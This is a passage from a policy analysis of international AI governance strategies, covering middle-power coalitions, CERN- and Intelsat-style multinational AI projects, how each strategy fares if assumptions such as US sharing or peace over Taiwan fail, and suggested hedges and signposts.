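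Verification is probably good enough to check a limit on the largest training runs, if both governments allowed access, but not a ban on research or on small hidden projects. The two governments could learn more about what verification can do by letting each other's technicians test monitoring equipment in one ordinary commercial data centre in each country. The test would expose few secrets and could begin before anyone agreed on a limit. A government that refused even this would be very unlikely to accept the MIRI draft, so proposing the test would be a better way than another summit to judge whether an agreement is possible.

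## Coalitions of middle powers and multinational AI projects

A treaty between the US and China would leave other countries waiting for those two governments to agree. Some people would rather start with the middle powers, states such as the UK, France, Canada, Japan and India that have real influence but no leading AI developer. One plan is for these states to press the US and China to stop building superintelligence. Another is for them to build advanced AI together, and a third is for them to join an American project with enough votes to restrain it.

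### Carney's speech and home-grown AI

The political opening for middle-power coalitions came on 20 January 2026, while President Trump was threatening Denmark over Greenland. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) told the World Economic Forum that the old order was not coming back. He said great powers were using tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons, and that a middle power bargaining alone with one of them does so from weakness. He wanted middle powers to share the cost of becoming less dependent. He said Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers", the latter being the giant cloud companies.

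Carney wanted different coalitions for different issues rather than another league of democracies, and had just agreed to strategic partnerships with China and Qatar. This approach avoids the arguments over membership that held back the Community of Democracies, but countries that work together on one issue have no obligation to support each other on others.

Some governments were already investing in sovereign AI. Britain had set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 with up to £500 million. In early June 2026 Carney published a national strategy and warned that AI could be "weaponised" against Canadians (South China Morning Post, *Canada PM unveils AI strategy, warns of foreign dominance*, 2026). A day earlier, the European Commission had announced its own plan to rely less on American technology (PYMNTS, *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan*, 2026). Both came out before Washington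 cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models, and the cut-off greatly increased support for such plans. Within a week of it, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who had an obvious interest in selling home-grown AI, warned Europe of "total irrelevance" without it (Digital Journal, *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech*, 2026).

### An agreement to stop the great powers

The most confrontational plan comes from the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*. They think a middle power that does nothing is making a "Vassal's Wager", in which it sides with one superpower and hopes that the winner will respect its sovereignty and keep superintelligence under control, though it can't influence either outcome.

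Under their agreement, members would accept inspections and limits like those in MIRI's draft treaty. They would stop selling AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of non-members' AI services. If a non-member continued dangerous research, all the members would respond together, moving from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

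The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. The second condition is much harder for rich countries to meet. The EU, the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia produce roughly 30 per cent of world GDP but have only about 9 per cent of its people. They would need India to join, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria.

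Conjecture and ControlAI hope that the coalition would then keep growing, because each new member adds to the disadvantages of staying out. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other. They concede that the embargo would have to work before a superpower thinks superintelligence is close, because at that point it might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory.

### A CERN for AI

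CERN is the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Supporters of a similar body for AI admire its single main site and its stable funding, which a treaty guarantees. Each member country sends one scientific and one political delegate to CERN's governing council, according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*.

The most detailed blueprint is *Building CERN for AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposes a laboratory whose first members would be the EU, its neighbours in the European Economic Area, and trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. The laboratory would need €30–35 billion for its first three years, mainly from the EU, member governments and companies. A board of member countries would have final control, and two expert boards would check that the work served its mission and that the laboratory scaled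 up and released its systems responsibly. Some researchers would work in-house, while programme directors would pay outside teams to pursue riskier ideas.

Under this plan, the laboratory would gain influence without threats, by making AI that European hospitals and manufacturers trusted enough to use. It might one day work at the frontier. CERN's founding treaty requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work, but a frontier laboratory with powerful models would have to keep secrets, perhaps even from some of its members. The blueprint suggests tiers of membership for this reason.

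The European Commission's own version is called RAISE. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, warns in *The RAISE trilemma* that without more focus RAISE could end up "being everything and nothing at once". The AI researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens have a similar worry. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises their argument that Europe needs one real centre as well as computers spread across the continent.

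### An Intelsat for AI

Intelsat, an international organisation, built the first global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats Intelsat as proof that a leading country will sometimes share a strategic technology when it doesn't have to.

In 1962 the United States was far ahead in communications satellites and could have built a network alone. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and a system that reached developing countries. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival but realised they couldn't. In 1964 they founded Intelsat with the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members put in money and received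 satellite service, a return on their investment and access to the technology.

Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the network. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent, but it needed another 12.5 per cent for 14 kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so some Europeans had to agree. If members had not agreed after 60 days on certain matters, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could only delay a launch.

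The American share in Intelsat shrank as countries joined, though the rules kept it above half. The bigger change came when the founders renegotiated the agreement, as they had promised to do. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent regardless of how much the United States used the system, and an American company lost the job of managing the network. The US government had expected its technical lead to fade, so it had accepted less influence later in exchange for a quick deal and control of the early decisions. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competition had grown and the Cold War had ended.

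Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The note is explicitly tentative. Its nine founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work inside it. The shares would go to:

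- the United States: 52 per cent
- the other eight founders together: 15 per cent
- all countries that agree to stop training frontier models: 10 per cent
- later investors, including companies: 23 per cent

Only countries could vote. The United States could take most decisions alone, but releasing a model's weights or changing its basic goals would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The founders requirement is probably the more important one. If companies bought all of the remaining 23 per cent and their shares carried no votes, the American 52 per cent would amount to just over two-thirds of the votes, but the United States would still need the support of five of the other eight founders.

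Allies would also need protection if the United States took over the project. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could trigger kill switches. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, if engineers could make that work. These safeguards matter more than they did for satellites, because a promise to give up votes later offers little protection if one member has superintelligence by then, and a government that expects its lead to grow has less reason to make the promise.

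| | Middle-power agreement | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any states that together pass the 20 per cent thresholds | European countries and partners such as Canada | The United States and eight allies, then others |
| Funding | No joint project, but members lose trade | €30–35 billion over three years | Members buy shares |
| Control | Agreed red lines trigger penalties | A board of member countries | An American majority, with limits on major decisions |
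| Route to influence | Economic pressure, and force as a last resort | Its own research and models | Votes, kill switches and chip supplies |

Between them, these plans depend on four assumptions: middle powers share enough interests, they have leverage the leaders can't ignore, members won't defect, and somebody will provide the money and compute. The CERN plan depends least on leverage and most on money.

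### Whether middle powers want the same things

The Carnegie Endowment notes that there is no agreed definition or list of middle powers. For AI, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) offers a workable definition: a place that hosts no frontier developer but can still affect how companies use their models there, through its market, regional influence or regulations. This definition groups countries by what they lack, and they may have little else in common.

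Some middle powers do well by refusing to choose a side. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) calls them "technological swing states" and studies three.

South Korea, an American ally that sent more than half of its chip exports to China in 2024, delays and hedges. When the United States restricted chipmaking equipment, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their factories in China. Singapore works with different partners on different tasks and has built a reputation for testing and certifying AI. India tries to change the focus of the discussion, and as host of the G20 in 2023 it moved attention from security towards development and inclusion.

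Tran argues that such states benefit because AI models are hard to understand. If the United States and China can't see inside each other's systems, both may come to rely on audits and certificates from someone they trust. This is plausible, and a treaty would need people to do this work. But the three cases don't show either power changing how it develops frontier AI because of a broker. The Korean waivers, the most concrete gain, depended on American officials who were considering withdrawing them by mid-2025. Tran also cautions that three cases are only a first exploration, and that the states may not have planned these strategies.

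If Tran is right, the agreement to stop superintelligence has a serious problem. South Korea and India would have to accept automatic penalties against both great powers and give up the freedom of manoeuvre that makes them influential.

### Leverage and defection

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht praises Conjecture and ControlAI for being honest about what stopping the great powers would take, but rejects their plan as an "all-in strategy with no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". Countries that joined would lose trade with their most important partners and have nothing to fall back on if the pressure failed. Washington could also offer any of them a separate deal.

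A simple example shows when a member would accept. Suppose 20 members together raise the chance of stopping superintelligence by 10 percentage points, and each contributes equally. If one leaves, the chance falls by half a point. Leaving is in that country's interest if staying means giving up more than 0.5 per cent of what it thinks success is worth. A government that expects superintelligence to destroy its country would stay, but one that is only fairly worried would probably take the deal. In practice, the contributions would be unequal. The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, might account for several points alone, so Washington would have good reason to approach it first.

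A coalition would spread retaliation among its members, and its agreement could include penalties for leaving. But harsh penalties would also discourage governments from joining.

The usual reply to Leicht is that middle powers are stronger than he suggests because of their place in the chip supply chain, their markets and their legitimacy. He accepts that the supply chain gives them leverage, but thinks using it would be "economically suicidal". It would also work slowly, since existing data centres would keep running without new machines from ASML. Threatening to use this leverage seems more useful for winning modest concessions, such as votes in a joint project, than for forcing a superpower to stop.

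Franklin wants middle powers to set mandatory safety rules for every model that operates in their territory, so that companies comply whatever the US government thinks. Leicht answers that a company can ask the US government to retaliate against any rule it finds too burdensome. He thinks this kind of regulation worked best when few politicians were paying attention, which is no longer true of AI.

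Trade offers some evidence that a coalition can be legitimate without the United States. After the World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working, a group of members set up a substitute. WITA's *A Middle Power Agenda for the Global Trading System* reports that it now covers most of world trade, even though the United States is not a member. But the comparison with an AI embargo is limited, because China takes part in the substitute and its members give up far less than an embargo would require.

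Leicht would rather have middle powers defend themselves against AI misuse and protect their economies. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* similarly advises them to build factories, robots and chips rather than frontier models. Chatham House describes another option, committing fully to one superpower in return for guaranteed access. Such a guarantee has been harder to believe in since June 2026. Defences and factories are better hedges because they keep their value whether or not a coalition forms.

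### Money and compute

The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that the laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete by 2026. This is roughly equivalent to a million H100s, or nearly as much computing power as SpaceX's Colossus 2. The EU's existing "AI factories" could each spend at most €400 million on computing, enough for about 5,000 of those superchips. Even €35 billion over three years is small compared with what Microsoft alone spent in 2025.

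Actual programmes are smaller still:

- SPRIND, Germany's innovation agency, is running a European contest with up to €25 million per team. SPRIND's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?* promises to help up to three winners raise up to €1 billion each, but not until autumn 2028.
- The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge will help one winner train a model with at least 400 billion parameters, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge* (2026). The Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model with 671 billion in December 2024.
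- France, Germany and the European Commission have planned a frontier laboratory with public and private money. It had the backing of 30 leading researchers by January, as Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, reported.

Three separate efforts also divide the talent and computing power that a CERN for AI was meant to concentrate. The efforts could still produce useful models for European companies and governments, which is a much easier goal than catching up with frontier models.

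### What middle powers have signed

No government had adopted any of the three designs by early December 2026. The closest to a joint position on safety is the Paris call of 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as its first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and France's Mistral. The signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models, independent evaluation and a public collection of testing tools and results, and they named loss of control among the risks.

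The companies also agreed to give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. But Josh Scott (2026) reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that nobody has explained how anyone would enforce these commitments, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India were not among the first signatories either. The six governments represent about 7 per cent of world GDP and less than 2 per cent of the world's people, far below the thresholds that Conjecture and ControlAI set.

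Smaller deals have been easier to reach. Britain and Canada renewed an AI security partnership in October, agreeing to share information about frontier risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). Canada is also working with Germany. Its AI minister visited Berlin in early November to discuss sovereignty and cooperation with European partners (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships*, 2026). These partnerships give each country more expertise and choice of suppliers, but neither commits a government to withhold anything from Washington or Beijing.

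## How each strategy fares when its assumptions fail

A strategy is robust if it still works when the beliefs behind it turn out to be wrong. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) warns that planners who predict one future and then act on it tend to go wrong in one of two ways. Either they can't agree on the prediction and get stuck, or they agree on it and the plan breaks when something else happens. The paper recommends testing strategies against hundreds of possible futures instead. Five failures are enough to bring out the main differences between the six current AI strategies:

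- **The US stops sharing:** Allies lose access to American frontier models, chips or both.
- **The leading AI state is no longer a liberal democracy:** It may still hold elections, but its courts and legislature no longer restrain the government.
- **Washington and Beijing make a deal without US allies:** The allies learn the terms afterwards.
- **China draws level:** Chinese models are as good as American ones, and China has enough chips to use them widely.
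- **War breaks out over Taiwan:** New supplies of advanced chips mostly stop.

In the table, "fails" means the strategy could no longer do its main job, and "weakens" means it would do that job less well or with less support. "Gains" means the assumption's failure would make the strategy easier to adopt or more likely to work.

| Strategy | US stops sharing | Leader no longer a liberal democracy | US–China deal without allies | China draws level | War over Taiwan |
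|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summits and institutes | Weakens | Unaffected | Gains | Weakens | Weakens |
| Coalition of democracies | Fails | Fails | Weakens | Fails | Weakens |
| Chip controls | Weakens | Unaffected | Weakens | Fails | Weakens |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Unaffected | Unaffected | Gains | Gains | Fails |
| US–China agreement | Unaffected | Weakens | Gains | Gains | Fails |
| Middle-power plans | Gains | Unaffected | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |

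These marks are judgements, and a strategy with good marks can still be dangerous. Deterrence by sabotage hardly depends on allies or democracy, but it could start a war even if all its assumptions held. Some assumptions are also more likely to fail than others. On V-Dem's measure, the United States has already stopped being a liberal democracy, whereas a war over Taiwan is fairly unlikely in any one year.

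### The contested cells

**The US stops sharing.** This has partly happened. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the early release of a new model to the United States, Digital Journal reported in *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). By NATO's July summit, Washington was deciding which allies could use the models with the strongest cyber abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026).

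Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks Europeans have overreacted. He sees the June cut-off as a hasty response to a security scare, and points out that Washington can pressure allies in less self-destructive ways than shutting off its most profitable companies. He is probably right about the motive. But he also reports that the EU's top digital official asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models before joining Pax Silica and got nothing, and that the US has since tightened its controls on frontier models. A coalition built on sharing fails if its leader won't promise to share, whatever the leader's motive.

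Chip controls would weaken but survive, because the Netherlands and Japan have so far kept theirs through worse quarrels. But they might not agree to stricter ones. France dropped its objections to the EU joining Pax Silica only after informal assurances that Europe would not have to copy American chip controls. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that when Washington tried in November to turn the group into a wider economic security pact, EU countries worried about vague definitions and their freedom to regulate.

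Middle-power plans gain political support but no computing power when Washington stops sharing. The EU and Canada are already looking for ways to bargain together, but a European laboratory would still need American chips, and the plan modelled on Intelsat needs the United States as a member.

**The leading state is no longer a liberal democracy.** A coalition of democracies would give its leading state overwhelming power on the understanding that courts and voters would restrain how that state used it. Without those restraints, the other members would be helping to create the unchecked power they feared. Alliances can survive undemocratic members, as NATO did with Portugal, which was a dictatorship when it helped found the alliance in 1949, but Portugal was a minor member.

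If a US president had fewer limits, a US–China agreement would be weaker because a secret American project would be less likely to come to light. The president could bind companies to a treaty more easily, but could also break it more easily. For middle powers, the kind of regime in Washington seems to matter less than how it treats them. At Davos, for instance, Carney complained about coercion.

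**Washington and Beijing make a deal without allies.** Aschenbrenner's version of the coalition is meant to end in an offer to China, so a deal could fit the strategy, but leaving out allies who had given up Chinese sales for the coalition would damage it. Chips are the obvious thing for Beijing to ask for, and the H200 sales show that Washington will sometimes trade them away.

The safety institutes might gain, because China's absence is the biggest gap in their network and inspectors would need tested methods. This is one of the weaker marks in the table, since the two governments could use their own experts. A deal limiting superintelligence would also give some middle powers the result they wanted, but they would have no say in its terms.

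If China draws level with the United States, the strategies that depend on a lead fail almost by definition. Chip controls would weaken rather than fail if China matched American models but still lacked chips, because the shortage would limit how many customers it could serve and how many AI researchers it could run at once.

It is harder to judge whether parity would help an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest if the expected harm from losing control outweighs the benefit of building it first. A smaller advantage for the winner strengthens this case, as does doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that growing shared risks, such as misuse, could lead rivals to cooperate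 on nonproliferation.

But two evenly matched states could each still hope for an enormous prize, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes fewer precautions when it knows its rival is close. History nonetheless slightly favours the view that parity makes agreement easier. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up, and not in the 1950s, when America was far ahead. Parity at least removes the leader's best reason for refusing limits, which is that it expects to win.

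Deterrence gains for a similar reason. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. Threats of sabotage are under the most strain when one state is on the cusp, and close rivals would spend less time in that phase. CNAS also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. If leaders believed this, they would have less reason to strike.

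**War breaks out over Taiwan.** No strategy would gain. Deterrence would fail because the two sides would already be attacking each other, and data centres would be ordinary targets. Neither side would let in the other's inspectors, so an agreement would have to wait until the war ended.

War might make the coalition more united, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did Europe, though the coalition would be short of new chips. War could even lead to a joint AI project, but such cooperation may end when the war does. Britain joined the American atomic bomb project in 1943, and Congress cut off Britain's access to nuclear secrets in 1946.

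### What MIRI and RAND's scenarios leave out

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and later use them. In the "US National Project", the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI worldwide. In "Light-Touch", governments continue to leave private companies mostly alone. "Threat of Sabotage" resembles the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

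| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Lock-in here means that the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

MIRI's own preferred strategy, a halt, scores best, partly because Barnett and Scher based their ratings mainly on the description of each scenario. The ratings for a halt therefore assume that governments achieve one. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback, but it doesn't affect the scores. If a halt is unlikely to happen, pursuing one could be a worse choice than its scores suggest.

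The more useful part of the work describes how one scenario can turn into another. A national project with poor security invites sabotage. Sabotage works as a deterrent only if each side can see what the other is doing, and the monitoring this requires could grow into something like an off switch. So when a strategy's assumptions fail, the result may be a different strategy rather than a catastrophe, which is a good reason to prepare for the second strategy while still attempting the first.

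Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, took inspiration from RAND's own Assumption-Based Planning. They sorted possible futures by whether one actor or several develop AGI, and by whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both or never arrives because development stops. This gave eight scenarios, which they revised after interviewing 26 experts and former policymakers. They chose scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood, and wrote out the assumptions behind each.

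Several scenarios match the failures in the first table. In "Cold War 2", China catches up with the United States, and their rivalry leaves little room to cooperate on safety. In "The Corked Bottle", an AI accident leads to a treaty, but inspections are patchy and both powers secretly break it. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", the American lead grows so large that China fears permanent decline and may threaten Taiwan. This last scenario is awkward for supporters of a coalition or chip controls, because war breaks out while their strategy is succeeding.

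In the RAND scenario most like Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies leads, and Pavel and colleagues make this depend on allied cooperation too. In another of their scenarios, "The New '90s", the United States is more than a year ahead, depends far less on other countries and decides who gets access to AGI. They count this as a future that empowers the United States, but for Britain or Japan it could be the first failure in the table.

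None of the eight scenarios is about the United States ceasing to be a liberal democracy, though Barnett and Scher list "authoritarian power grabs" among the dangers of a national project. None of their scenarios centres on a split between Washington and its allies either. Since both studies came out in 2025, these two failures have come closest to happening. American researchers writing mainly for American officials may find them hard to imagine, or hard to include in a report.

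### When one election decides several assumptions

Suppose a plan rests on five assumptions, each with an 80 per cent chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

0.8⁵ = 33 per cent

But assumptions about sharing with allies, respect for courts and steady export controls may all depend on who is president of the United States. Suppose the next presidential election has two equally likely results. After one, each assumption has a 95 per cent chance of holding, and after the other, 65 per cent. The average is still 80 per cent, but the chance that all five hold is now

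½ × 0.95⁵ + ½ × 0.65⁵ = 44 per cent

The plan's chances improve because its failures now tend to occur together, which leaves more cases with no failures. The chance that all five assumptions hold is 77 per cent after the good result and 12 per cent after the bad one.

This is worse news for anyone relying on several plans. Imagine three plans, each with five such assumptions of its own, and all sensitive to the same election. Someone who thought that their 44 per cent chances were independent would expect all three to fail about 17 per cent of the time. The correct figure is

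½ × (1 − 0.95⁵)³ + ½ × (1 − 0.65⁵)³ = 35 per cent

If one of the three is replaced with a plan that doesn't depend on the election and has only a 33 per cent chance of working, the chance that all three fail drops to 28 per cent, even though the new plan is less likely to work than the old one.

The numbers are invented, but the coalition, chip controls and the institutes' access to American models all depend heavily on the White House, while a European testing law or a Canadian data centre depends on it much less. So people who support several strategies should ask what could make them all fail at once, and include at least one that would survive it. A war over Taiwan is the hardest shared cause of failure to plan for, because it would damage all six strategies.

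### Hedges and what they cost

Some steps are worth taking under most of the strategies and keep much of their value after most of the failures.

**Domestic testing rules** let a government check models made or sold in its territory, whatever its allies and rivals do. They take up developers' time and require expert staff, who are scarce. Narayanan and colleagues warn that governments that carry out several proposals at once may overburden the same few auditors. Testing rules also give a government power over developers, and that power becomes dangerous if the courts no longer restrain the government. A law that specifies the tests and allows appeals would reduce this danger.

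**Security for model weights** protects a lead from theft and keeps dangerous models away from terrorists. It would also support a treaty by making it harder to steal a banned model and run it in secret. Developers would have to spend more, give fewer staff access and accept slower research. Strong security also conflicts with two strategies. A coalition has more copies to protect if its members share models, and deterrence requires rivals to be able to see what they are threatening.

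**Verification research** helps most with an agreement, but better monitoring would also make deterrence less prone to false alarms, and chip tracking would help enforce export controls. The research is cheap compared with a large data centre. Its main drawback is the time it takes, since tamper-resistant monitoring devices are still years away. Scher and colleagues warn that some advances in AI could rule out reliable verification, so waiting could make the research worthless. Barnett and Scher's off switch is a much larger version of this hedge, in which governments would build the technical and legal means to stop AI development without deciding in advance to use them.

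**Incident channels** require little more than officials' time, and the United States and China have already agreed to set one up. They would be most valuable in a crisis over Taiwan, if the other side answered. Governments could come to rely on a channel that stops working when they need it. In February 2023, China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

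Making power grids, hospitals and networks harder to disrupt is more expensive, but it would help after any of the five failures. Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States work on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a RAND exercise about a crisis involving AI and cyberattacks wanted tougher infrastructure, a detailed response plan and a way to analyse AI and cyber threats quickly, all in place beforehand. Resilience may matter even more for countries without frontier developers. RAND suggests that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could later overtake the winner if it handled the disruption better.

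### Whether hedging spreads effort too thin

The usual objection to pursuing several strategies at once is that there may not be enough time. Some heads of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends investments that pay off in many scenarios, but concedes that many of these investments may not mature in time if those forecasts are right. A small group of experts who divide their work among six strategies could fail to finish any of them.

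How serious this is depends on how much the hedges take away from the main plan. Suppose the main plan has a 44 per cent chance of working, and a hedge diverts enough money and talent to lower that to 42 per cent. The hedge is worthwhile if it prevents disaster in more than about 3 per cent of the cases where the main plan fails. If four hedges together lower the main plan's chance to 36 per cent, they have to prevent disaster in at least 12.5 per cent of those cases, so a long list of small hedges is not as easy to justify as a single one.

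The timeline also affects which hedges make sense. If superintelligence arrives before 2029, neither the next presidential election nor a device that takes five years to develop will affect the outcome, but an incident channel or a testing agreement could be ready within months. If it is ten years away, there is time for the slower hedges, but there are also more elections and crises to guard against.

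*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* also makes a political argument against putting everything into one plan. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote it, argues that people who feel they must find a plan "sufficient" to make things go well end up trying to control everyone else. He says others notice and resist, and that the resistance grows as AI becomes more important. He would rather people made contributions that help if the rest of the world cooperates. Testing methods and verification tools fit this description better than a race for a decisive lead does.

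### Signposts

A government could watch for the failure of each assumption in the first table.

| Assumption | Signpost of failure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The US shares AI with its allies | Another frontier model that only Americans may use, or allied institutes losing access before release | Both have happened at least once, and the EU has no guarantee of access |
| The leading AI state is a liberal democracy | A further fall in its V-Dem score, or a government that defies a final court ruling | V-Dem has downgraded the United States, but courts still sometimes rule against the government on AI |
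| Washington won't make a deal with Beijing behind its allies' backs | Chip sales appear in US–China talks on AI, or allies learn of terms from the press | The two leaders have agreed on "minimum guardrails" but published few details |
| The US keeps its lead | Chinese factories make advanced chips in volume with their own EUV machines, or the gap in models closes for several releases running | The gap in released models is about three months, but Huawei's chip output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's |
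| Taiwan stays at peace | China starts inspecting or turning back merchant ships, or insurers stop covering them | China practised a blockade in December 2025 but has not imposed one |

The signposts for the American lead are the hardest to observe, because companies keep their best models private. CNAS wants the US government to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models, but warns that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment. Chip production changes more slowly and is easier to measure, so it may be the better guide.

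People can also practise responding to a signpost before it appears. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants face a crisis that is also a signpost of a larger change, and have to work out its meaning with someone playing the national security adviser. An allied government could run a similar exercise on losing access to American models. A warning about Taiwan might come only days or weeks before chip shipments stopped, so a country that needed more chips for a hospital system or a testing institute would have to buy them well in advance.
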